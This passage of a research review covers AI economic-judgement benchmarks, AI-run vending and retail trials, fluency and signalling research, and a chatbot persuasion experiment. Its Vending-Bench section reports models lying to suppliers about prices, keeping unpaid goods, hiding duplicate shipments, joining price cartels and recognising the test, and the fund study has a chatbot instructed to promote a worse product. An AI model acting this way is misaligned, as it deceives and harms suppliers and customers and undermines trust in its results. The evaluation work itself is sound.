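An exam is a cheaper way to test economic judgement. *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024) divides rational choice into 64 elements, from arithmetic and ignoring sunk costs to choosing the best response to a competitor. It tests 49 of them with 24,500 multiple-choice questions generated by GPT-4 Turbo. In one question, job P pays $82,500 a year, while job Q pays $75,000 plus a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. The right answer is job Q, because its expected salary is $85,000.

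The questions have grades from 1 to 13. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of 14 models, was excellent up to grade 5 and decent up to grade 7, but did no better than guessing from grade 9. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters couldn't reliably beat guessing. These results are several model generations old, but the design has an advantage over a simulation because it can locate a weakness. The harder elements build on simpler ones, so if a model fails to find a dominated option (one that is worse than another in every possible outcome), researchers can test it on comparing payoffs, one of the skills required. Raman and colleagues also report each model's worst result across subject areas, which would expose a model that correctly ignores sunk costs in a factory but not in a software project.

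The job question gives the 50% chance of a bonus, but someone with a real offer would have to find out how often the company pays it. Gathering such information is most of the work in EconEvals, where the agent has to infer product effectiveness or demand from the results of its own actions. STEER and EconEvals tested different generations of models, so their results can't show how well STEER scores predict performance in EconEvals.

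### Choices without a single right answer

Many business choices involve conflicting goals. Fish and colleagues designed what they call litmus tests for these choices, which measure how a model balances the goals rather than whether it is right. Each test gives a litmus score for that balance, a competency score for handling a single goal, and a reliability score for handling conflicting ones.

In the patience test, the model chooses between $100 now and a larger sum later on behalf of a user. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year should wait a year for anything above about $105.13. The litmus score is the interest rate that best fits the model's choices, and the reliability score falls as the choices fit that rate less closely. To measure competency, the researchers tell the model which interest rate to use.

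In the other main test, the model assigns four workers to tasks of different sizes over 30 periods. Larger tasks bring higher pay, and productive workers earn the company more on the same task. The model has to maximise revenue and minimise differences in pay, without being told how much each goal matters. Equalising pay costs the company roughly 30% of its highest possible revenue. A litmus score of 0 means the model favoured equality, and 1 means it favoured revenue.

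| Model | Implied interest rate | Litmus score, revenue against equality | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

(Competency and reliability are for the test of revenue against equality.)

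Without the two extra scores, a reader could easily misinterpret the litmus score. Gemini 1.5 Pro's litmus score of 0.33 may reflect poor performance at the task rather than a moderate preference for equality, since its competency score was 0.71. Claude 4.1 Opus was good at both goals separately, and its average litmus score of 0.19 suggests a stronger preference for equality, but its runs all scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so it sometimes did nearly the opposite. The litmus score describes a stable tendency only when both extra scores are high, as they are for GPT-4.1.

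These tendencies can be expensive. GPT-4.1 consistently gave up nearly all the revenue that equal pay costs. Nobody had told it how to weigh the goals, so this wasn't an error, but a company that leaves the weights out of its instructions is letting its choice of model set them. The models' implied interest rates also differ enough to change decisions. On these averages, GPT-5 would give up $100 now for $108 in a year, but Gemini 3 Pro would not.

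The results were fairly robust to small changes. Fish and colleagues tried 36 user names in the patience prompt with six models, and the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in the implied interest rate. They also found that American respondents rated a developer's models as more favourable to the Democratic Party if those models leaned more towards equality. They take this to suggest that litmus scores predict behaviour elsewhere, although a comparison of four developers is weak evidence for that.

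### A year with a vending machine

The vending-machine simulation that Fish and colleagues contrast with their pricing task comes from Andon Labs, a company that sets up AI agents to run simulated and real businesses. In the original version, the agent ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each step was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens. Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in "meltdown" loops of irrelevant messages, from which they rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) filled up.

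Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It looks for suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the vending machine and pays $2 a day for the location. Demand varies with price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. An agent that can't pay the fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Otherwise, its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. A run has about 2,000 turns, while the other agent tests on a slide published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) have 175 or fewer.

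The next table combines results from the leaderboard, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and from a Chinese news item, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
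| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

Grok 4.3 ended with less than the $500 it started with, and Grok 4.7 made about $10,000. The top score on the leaderboard has risen by about $822 a month. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Claude Opus 5, however, so newer models don't always earn more. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently with suppliers or finding better ones.

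Small differences in rank mean little because each average comes from only five or six runs. Claude Opus 5 leads the older Claude Opus 4.7 by $245, but its published margin is ±$2,094. The balance also excludes the cost of running the model, which is $810 a year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Deducting this cost shrinks the gap between them from about $1,090 to about $380.

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, although it had the highest accuracy on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience. 新智元 reports that it placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also recognised the test. Its output referred to the original paper and to the way the simulation calculates demand, and it treated a supplier's bankruptcy and a customer's complaint as possible tricks. This suspicion was partly justified, because the published description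 of the test mentions both. Andon Labs thinks the resulting caution only partly explains the low score. Still, a company can't easily tell how much of this behaviour would disappear when the model deals with real suppliers.

### Profits made with false statements

The bank balance doesn't show how the agent earned the money. In September 2026, Andon Labs read the emails, notes and reasoning of three new models and found that all three had deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. The model then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00. The competitor matched that false price, which improved the model's score.

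GPT-6 Sol also invented a competing quote and kept goods that it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. But GPT-6 Astra came second in the table without telling any lies that Andon Labs could find, so high scores don't require deception.

These statements differ from hallucinations, though a supplier reading the email couldn't tell the two apart. Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false price as a lie only if the correct one was in the text available to the model, or if the reasoning shows that the model made the number up on purpose. Better access to the facts can correct a misremembered price, but it wouldn't have stopped Claude Opus 5.5, which had the right price and wrote a different one.

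Andon Labs also had the three models compete at the same location in four games. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and averaged $10,530, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. All three earned 12% to 27% less than they did alone, so results from a market without rivals overstate what an agent would earn in most real markets. Competition also gives agents an incentive to fix prices. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. This matters to a company that lets an agent set its prices, because a cartel can raise profits but also expose the owner to legal action.

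### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small vending business in Anthropic's office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the agent, called Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office's messaging system.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers the company's vending agents, which served real customers, and concludes that they were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves". The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned poorly and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff regularly stepped in.

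One agent offered customers credit at its Happy Hour price, which the report compares to a loan on terrible terms. If the discount were 20%, a customer could pay $80 now for $100 worth of goods later. The shop would in effect borrow $80 and repay $100, perhaps within days. An agent could announce such an offer clearly and cheerfully without saying anything false.

Customers can also set out to exploit an agent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls a machine, with hardware and software handled by Andon Labs, that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. Its headline describes Andon Labs' later shop in San Francisco as having no customers and losing money fast. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is much more positive about a Stockholm café, where an agent called Mona received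 a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. But a busy café isn't necessarily profitable, and the article describes this one two weeks after the handover, when curiosity about the owner may still have been bringing people in.

The most recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, tested more businesses. Three current models each came up with five business ideas and carried them out. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. The product also had to be something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026.

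| Model | Businesses | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. A program that spent none of its $1,000 would have done better. Claude Fable 5.2 made four sales each with Santa Picked Up, a Christmas service, and another business called Rescheck Desk. Its funeral-programme service made two sales but lost $503.

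These losses are weak evidence about whether the businesses could have worked. A new company pays for advertising before it has customers, and most companies run by people would also be losing money after three days. Without a group of human founders working under the same rules, we can't tell whether the models did badly. The trial does show that agents can do more unaided than before. In 2025, Andon Labs' staff regularly had to intervene when agents ran vending machines, while in late 2026 agents launched fifteen different businesses with no human help allowed.

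### Known answers or realistic conditions

How close the best models come to good performance depends heavily on the test. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had nearly reached the optimum in simulated procurement, and GPT-5 had removed about 90% of the conflicts in hard scheduling. A year later, the best balance in the vending simulation was about a quarter of what Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives as $63,000. If the leading score kept rising by $822 a month, reaching that amount would take more than four and a half years, though the pace of AI progress could easily change.

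The $63,000 is an estimate. A better strategy might earn more, but if the estimate is far too high, the best models may already be running the machine well. EconEvals avoids this uncertainty because the researchers wrote the equations. They can also trace a loss to its cause, such as an unspent budget or a price that didn't follow the market, and generate harder cases when models get too good. The cases are random, so a model can't have read the answers during training, but it could have read about Vending-Bench, as Claude Fable 5.2's output shows.

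Fish and colleagues had to leave out much of what makes business difficult so that they could calculate the best possible result. No supplier in EconEvals lies about its prices, no customer asks for a refund, and the list of possible actions never changes. A model that scores 99.6 in procurement has shown that it can find an excellent combination of products when the feedback is accurate. The manager choosing between Northgate and Halden also needs to know whether a supplier's delivery record is accurate and whether the company will still exist next year. Vending-Bench 2 includes some of these problems, and its best scores fall much further short of what Andon Labs considers possible, but the two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to realism.

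Real shops include all of these problems, but testing models in them is slow and hard to repeat. Andon Labs can run the simulated year six times per model and compare the results, whereas a real café has one location, one opening and one set of customers. A full year of trading would give a much better idea of an agent's judgement than 77 hours, but the model's developer would probably have replaced it by then.

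## Why readers take fluent writing for competence

The agents in those shops and simulations acted without anyone approving their plans. When a model only advises, a person reads its memo first and can reject it. This protects the company only if the reader can tell a sound memo from an unsound one, and good writing can make that harder. Psychologists have studied how ease of reading affects belief, and economists have studied what readers infer from the effort that good writing used to take.

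### Text that is easy to read

Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. It depends on the text, on what the reader already knows, and on incidental features such as the colour of the print. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, tested whether print colour could change what people believe. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in blue or red, which stood out well, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Half of the statements concerned obscure cities, so students often had to guess. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often.

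The effect was tiny, about 0.13 standard deviations; psychologists usually call 0.2 small. It also may not be robust. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied colour contrast in two online studies modelled on a 2008 experiment. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the higher contrast made reading easier, but they weren't more likely to judge those statements true.

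Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and the evidence for its effect on belief is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. One reviewer's report in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026) cites a study in which a warning reduced this effect if people saw it with the claims, but not if they saw it only when judging the claims later. A disclaimer that a manager reads just before signing the order may therefore not reduce the effect.

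In a 2009 review, the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that different kinds of ease, from a clear typeface to simple wording, affect judgement in similar ways. If so, clear sentences and good headings could also make a claim more believable. But a line of coloured trivia is much less like a business memo than the text used in financial experiments.

*Processing Fluency and Investors' Reactions to Disclosure Readability* (Rennekamp, 2012) compared small investors' reactions to more and less readable company disclosures. Readable text led them to raise their valuations more when the news was good and lower them more when it was bad. Rennekamp argues that ease of reading made investors feel they could rely on the document. Because readability strengthened reactions to both good and bad news, a clear memo that wrongly rejects a good supplier could do as much harm as one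 that wrongly recommends a bad supplier.

Clear writing may also discourage checking. In an experiment by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp with 203 people, those who first read a less readable disclosure gave more weight to information from outside the company, partly because they felt less comfortable judging the company from the disclosure alone (American Accounting Association, 2017). The researchers warn that investors may rely too much on readable disclosures. Likewise, a purchasing manager who reads a clear memo might be less inclined to check Northgate's 97% against the delivery records.

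### Writing as a signal of ability

An early version of *Labor market signals* (2026), by Abbas Nejad and colleagues, found that language models removed grammatical errors from job applicants' cover letters but made them less readable by using longer words. Such a letter can still impress an employer, because for a long time only someone able and willing to put in the work could produce one.

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action that takes time or money can reveal a hidden quality. Suppose half the applicants for a programming job are able, half are less able, and the employer can't tell which are which. Each can send a generic proposal, which takes no time, or write one tailored to the job. Able applicants can tailor a proposal quickly because they soon understand what the job involves, while less able ones need much longer. Suppose also that being taken for able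 raises an applicant's average earnings by $10, counting the chance of not getting the job.

| | Able applicant | Less able applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from passing for able | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of tailoring by hand | $4 | $15 |
| Tailors by hand? | Yes | No |
| Cost of tailoring with a language model | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Tailors with a language model? | Yes | Yes |

When applicants write by hand, only the able ones tailor their proposals, so the employer is right to treat a tailored proposal as proof of ability. With g for the gain, this works as long as

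cost for the able < g < cost for the less able

The proposal can signal ability as long as writing it would take a less able applicant more effort than it is worth, even if it demonstrates no skill that the job requires.

A language model brings both costs below g. If a is the share of able applicants and q is the share of less able ones who use a model, the chance that a tailored proposal comes from an able applicant is

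a / (a + (1 − a) × q)

If half the applicants are able (a = 1/2), the chance that a fluent proposal comes from an able applicant falls from 100% when nobody uses a model to 83% when a fifth of the less able applicants do, and to 50% when all of them do. The employer then learns nothing about ability from the proposal. An able applicant can't restore the signal by writing without a model, because the employer can't see how the text was written.

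Inside a company, too, a well-organised comparison of two suppliers used to mean that somebody had spent hours with the records. A manager who still assumes this is following a rule that used to work. Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, argue that people make the same mistake about themselves, taking work they produced with a model as evidence of their own skill. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test it in an experiment.

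### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used its internal records to study about 61,000 programming jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. These jobs attracted about 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool, which writes a proposal with one click. Employers can't see who used the tool.

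Galdin and Silbert used a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to score each proposal against the job post on nine criteria. Five measured tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the post and understood the goal, and four measured general quality, including clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal nearly identical to another by the same applicant got no tailoring points. Total scores ranged from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

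The researchers measured effort by the time between an applicant's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. The same applicant scored higher on proposals that took longer. A score one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Employers had good reason to favor higher scores, because hired workers who had them were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. About 41% of that association disappeared once the researchers accounted for effort, as one would expect if the proposal mattered largely as a sign of effort.

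Galdin and Silbert found that employers paid for tailoring but showed no significant willingness to pay for general quality, such as good English and a professional tone. A freelancer could polish these once and reuse them in every application.

The next table compares the period before ChatGPT with the last four months of the data.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
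| Price cut with the same effect as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Proposals written with the site's own tool averaged 11.9, a level that few applicants had reached by hand. Among these proposals, those that took more time tended to score lower. Effort still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers could no longer see it in the text. Scores varied more than before ChatGPT, though the differences no longer helped employers predict how good the work would be.

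Employers noticed and gave the score less weight. Before ChatGPT, three extra points raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The effect started to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and dropped to about 10% after the site introduced its tool. Readers can therefore learn to stop taking good writing for competence. These employers could compare dozens of proposals for the same job and soon found out whether the work got done, which probably helped them adjust. A manager who reads one memo at a time and never learns how the other supplier would have performed has much less evidence to learn from. Even on Freelancer.com, employers may not have adjusted fully, because they still treated a higher score as worth about $15 when it no longer predicted a better result.

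### What happened to hiring

These comparisons don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers, because ChatGPT may also have changed how productive freelancers were and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a more elaborate version of the two-type model. They estimated it using data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with proposals that carried no information.

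In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't make up for the lost signal by charging less. Other information about applicants, such as their reputation on the site, was a poor substitute because it explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers lost nothing overall, because lower wages roughly offset the weaker hires, but workers' total gain from the market dropped by 4%.

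The 19% and 14% are estimates of what would happen if writing lost all its value and nothing else changed, not changes observed after ChatGPT. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of the same site, also found that cover letters became less informative, but it found no evidence of an effect on wages or on how often employers and workers matched. It attributes this to employers having other credible signals, such as work histories, and warns that the damage could be greater in markets without them.

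Fluent writing has also become a weaker signal in hiring. *Labor market signals* reports two field experiments in which models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using models, they placed more value on high-quality letters that people had written themselves.

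Employers can also replace the lost signal with one that is still hard to fake. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. A company could run a similar trial of a language model that gives business advice, using a few past decisions whose results the company already knows.

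### Model confidence and human confidence

An employer can wait for the finished work, but someone who asks a model a question often has only the answer to go by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge from an explanation whether the answer is right, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their two main experiments had 301 American participants, each given 40 questions.

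GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, while GPT-4o mini gave short answers to trivia questions. For multiple choice, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, after the model answered, they asked it whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation, without seeing these probabilities, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

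For all three models, the participants' estimates matched the model's accuracy less closely than the model's own confidence did. This difference is called the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by overestimating the models' accuracy. With GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was about 0.29, and it was no lower for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

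The choice of questions may have widened this gap. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would reasonably expect the same here, and so would overestimate its accuracy on these questions.

The discrimination gap is less open to this objection because it depends on whether people give higher estimates to right answers than to wrong ones, not on how confident they are overall. The score, known as the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

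| Model | Questions | AUC of model confidence | AUC of human confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

### Longer explanations and expressed doubt

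In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each came in a long version, a short version and one that gave only the answer and the level of certainty. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of certainty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ease of reading probably doesn't explain the added confidence, since 115 words take more work to read than 34. The result fits the signalling account better, because a long explanation from a person usually reflects some thought. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read superficially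 and used length as a cue, but the study didn't test what participants inferred from length.

Expressed doubt strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure" and highest after "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model whose wording reflected its confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed, such as a doubtful explanation for a low-probability answer. Both gaps narrowed in this subset for all three models.

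Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model better, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice part, participants also answered each question themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who knew that an answer was doubtful still needed another way to find the right one, and the experiment didn't allow them to look anything up. A purchasing manager who reads "I am not sure about the 97%", however, can check the delivery records.

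The remedy also needs a good measure of the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities, which users normally don't see. Asking a model how sure it is may work less well. Most of the models that Gürdal and Torul tested on economists' questions reported nearly the same confidence whether or not their answers matched the panel's. Adding "I am not sure" to answers at random would make readers more cautious without helping them find the errors.

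Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why explanations sound surer than the probabilities warrant. People who rate answers during training may prefer long, detailed ones, so training makes such answers more common. Or, once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. The experiment doesn't show which is right, and all three models are now old. Newer models may express doubt more often, but a reader would still need to know whether they do so when their answers are more likely to be wrong.

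### When trusting fluent text is reasonable

One could object that people trust fluent text because it has served them well. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* examines this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a belief on new evidence. Applied to a report, the rule is:

odds that it is sound, given that it is fluent = odds before reading × (share of sound reports that are fluent / share of unsound reports that are fluent)

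Suppose that half of the reports a manager receives from junior analysts are sound. If 80% of the sound reports are well written but only 20% of the unsound ones are, a well-written report has an 80% chance of being sound, so the manager is right to consider the writing. If a language model writes all the reports, half are still sound, and 99% of both kinds are well written, a well-written report has only a 50% chance of being sound.

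Trusting fluent text is reasonable when accurate writers, or accurate texts, are more likely to be fluent than inaccurate ones. This often held for people, because good analysis and good writing both took ability and effort. It also held across generations of language models, since GPT-2 wrote worse and had less knowledge than GPT-4. It mostly fails when comparing two answers from the same current model, because both are well written. Inaccurate text can also be more likely to be fluent than accurate text. The models that Li and Liu trained on financial writing produced more professional text than the original model and invented far more figures.

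Ease of reading can also come from the content. The reviewer quoted in the *Peer Review File* points out that a claim is easier to process when it is coherent, widely accepted or consistent with what the reader knows, and that all of these are fair grounds for belief. But readers can't tell where the ease comes from, so they may attribute it to the content when it is due to the presentation. True statements feel easier to read than false ones only when people already know which are which. An experienced buyer who stumbles over a figure in a memo may therefore have noticed a real error, while a newcomer who reads the same memo without difficulty has learned very little about whether it is correct.

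A reader can also have good reason to trust a model that happens to write well. If 95 of its last 100 supplier comparisons turned out to be sound, the manager can reasonably expect the next one to be sound too, provided it concerns a similar purchase. The track record justifies that expectation, however well or badly the memo is written.

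## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Few people who ask a model for advice have a track record like that to go by, so they have to decide from the advice itself whether to follow it. Several experiments have measured how good the resulting decisions are by comparing people's choices with a known best option or with what happened later.

Advice is persuasive if it moves people towards the option it recommends, and sound if that option is the best one for them. A model can give persuasive but unsound advice because someone has told it to promote a product, or because it has made a mistake and argued well for the wrong conclusion. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but they won't protect a customer from a bank that tells its chatbot what to sell. It therefore matters whether an experiment tests models that were told to promote something or models that made mistakes.

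### Two funds, one always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested deliberate promotion. Participants chose between two funds that followed the same invented share index and differed only in their fees. Each fund charged an order commission on every purchase and a management fee on the final value. One had the lower commission and the other the lower management fee. Once an investor has settled on an amount, one fund is dominated, meaning it pays less whatever the index does, even though the fees look like a trade-off.

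With x for the amount invested in each period, β for the order commission and α for the management fee, an investor ends up with

(x − β) × (1 − α) × index growth

Suppose fund A has a 10% management fee and a commission of 1, while fund B has a 5% fee and a commission of 2. The table leaves out index growth, which is the same for both.

| Amount invested | Fund A | Fund B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
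| 10 | 9 × 0.90 = 8.10 | 8 × 0.95 = 7.60 | A |
| 20 | 19 × 0.90 = 17.10 | 18 × 0.95 = 17.10 | Equal |
| 50 | 49 × 0.90 = 44.10 | 48 × 0.95 = 45.60 | B |

Fund A, which has the lower commission, is better for investments below 20, and fund B, which has the lower management fee, is better above 20. The two are equal at 20, where (x − 1) × 0.90 equals (x − 2) × 0.95. At an investment of 50, fund B pays 91.20 against fund A's 88.20 if the index doubles, and 22.80 against 22.05 if it halves. No attitude to risk could justify choosing fund A at that amount, so the researchers can call the choice a mistake without knowing the investor's preferences.

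In the experiment, fund A charged 9% of the investment plus 2 units of play money, and fund B charged 3% plus 6 units. Fund A cost less for investments below about 66.7 units, and fund B cost less above that. In each of six periods, investors received 100 units and decided how many to invest, from 15 to 100, before seeing the exact fees, so the advice could affect only their choice of fund.

The researchers ran the experiment online in April and May 2026. One group of 300 investors chose without advice, and another group of 600 had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave the chatbot the fees, the investor's amount and an instruction to promote a randomly chosen fund. Investors didn't know about the instruction. The researchers also asked the model neutrally which fund was better for 1,000 random amounts, and it was right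 99% of the time, so when it recommended the worse fund to investors, it was following instructions rather than miscalculating.

### How far the advice moved people

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The share was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the dominated one. The next table shows the share for each kind of adviser.

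| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral label | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Chatbot, bank label | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Person working as a financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

The last column measures persuasion alone, since an adviser with no influence would score zero however good or bad the recommendations were.

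Investors resisted the bad advice a little more than the good. If everyone who ignored the neutral chatbot chose as they would have without it, about 65% followed it when it promoted the better fund, and 46% followed it when it promoted the worse one, even though that advice could only cost them money. They were also slightly less satisfied with the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund (3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08).

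Given the fees and the index's expected growth, choosing the dominated fund left an investor at most about nine pence worse off on average, compared with average earnings of £4.46. Some participants may have decided that the choice wasn't worth much thought. People choosing a real pension might look harder at the fees, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size outside the laboratory.

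### Disclosure and human advisers

A further 600 investors used the same chatbot but were told that their bank had provided it and that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this disclosure to make investors more sceptical. The results differed from those of the neutral chatbot by 2.8 points when the chatbot promoted the better fund and by 0.8 points when it promoted the worse one, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

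However, investors didn't learn from this disclosure how large the bonus was or which fund triggered it, so they had a reason to distrust the advice in general but not a recommendation of fund A in particular. A notice that the bank earns more from the recommended fund might have worked better, but Greubel and colleagues cite some evidence against that. In a 2026 study by Francesco Salvi and others, chatbots led people to select more sponsored products, and an explicit sponsorship notice didn't significantly reduce the effect.

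The human advisers each had a fund to promote and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. They swayed investors towards both the better and the worse fund, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot's effect was 9.9 points larger when the advice favoured the better fund and 13.6 points larger when it favoured the worse one. The two chatbot versions combined also had a larger effect than people who listed their job as financial adviser, by 6.4 and 3.6 points respectively. With only 200 investors in that group, neither difference is statistically reliable, so the experiment shows that the chatbot was more persuasive than lay people but not that it was more persuasive than professionals.

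It is less clear why the chatbot persuaded more people. Its messages tended to be longer than the human advisers' and slightly harder to read, so ease of reading probably isn't the reason. Both kinds of adviser argued mostly about fees, and investors usually sent only one message. GPT-5 mini rated how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, without being told who the adviser was. The chatbot averaged 6.22 and the human advisers 4.73. Accounting for this rating cut the gap in success from 12.2 points to 2.2.

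That explanation is close to circular, since the rating measures how persuasive the chatbot's text was, not why it was persuasive. GPT-5 mini was also rating its own text, although Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar ratings. And investors knew whether they were dealing with a chatbot or a person, so some may have trusted a machine more with a calculation.

Greubel and colleagues propose that when two products offer equivalent benefits and one never pays more than the other, a firm shouldn't recommend the worse one unless it documents a reason specific to the client. This rule doesn't rely on investors' scepticism, and a simple program could have applied it in this experiment. Real funds differ in more than their fees, so the rule would catch only the clearest cases.

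### Consultants and a problem that GPT-4 got wrong

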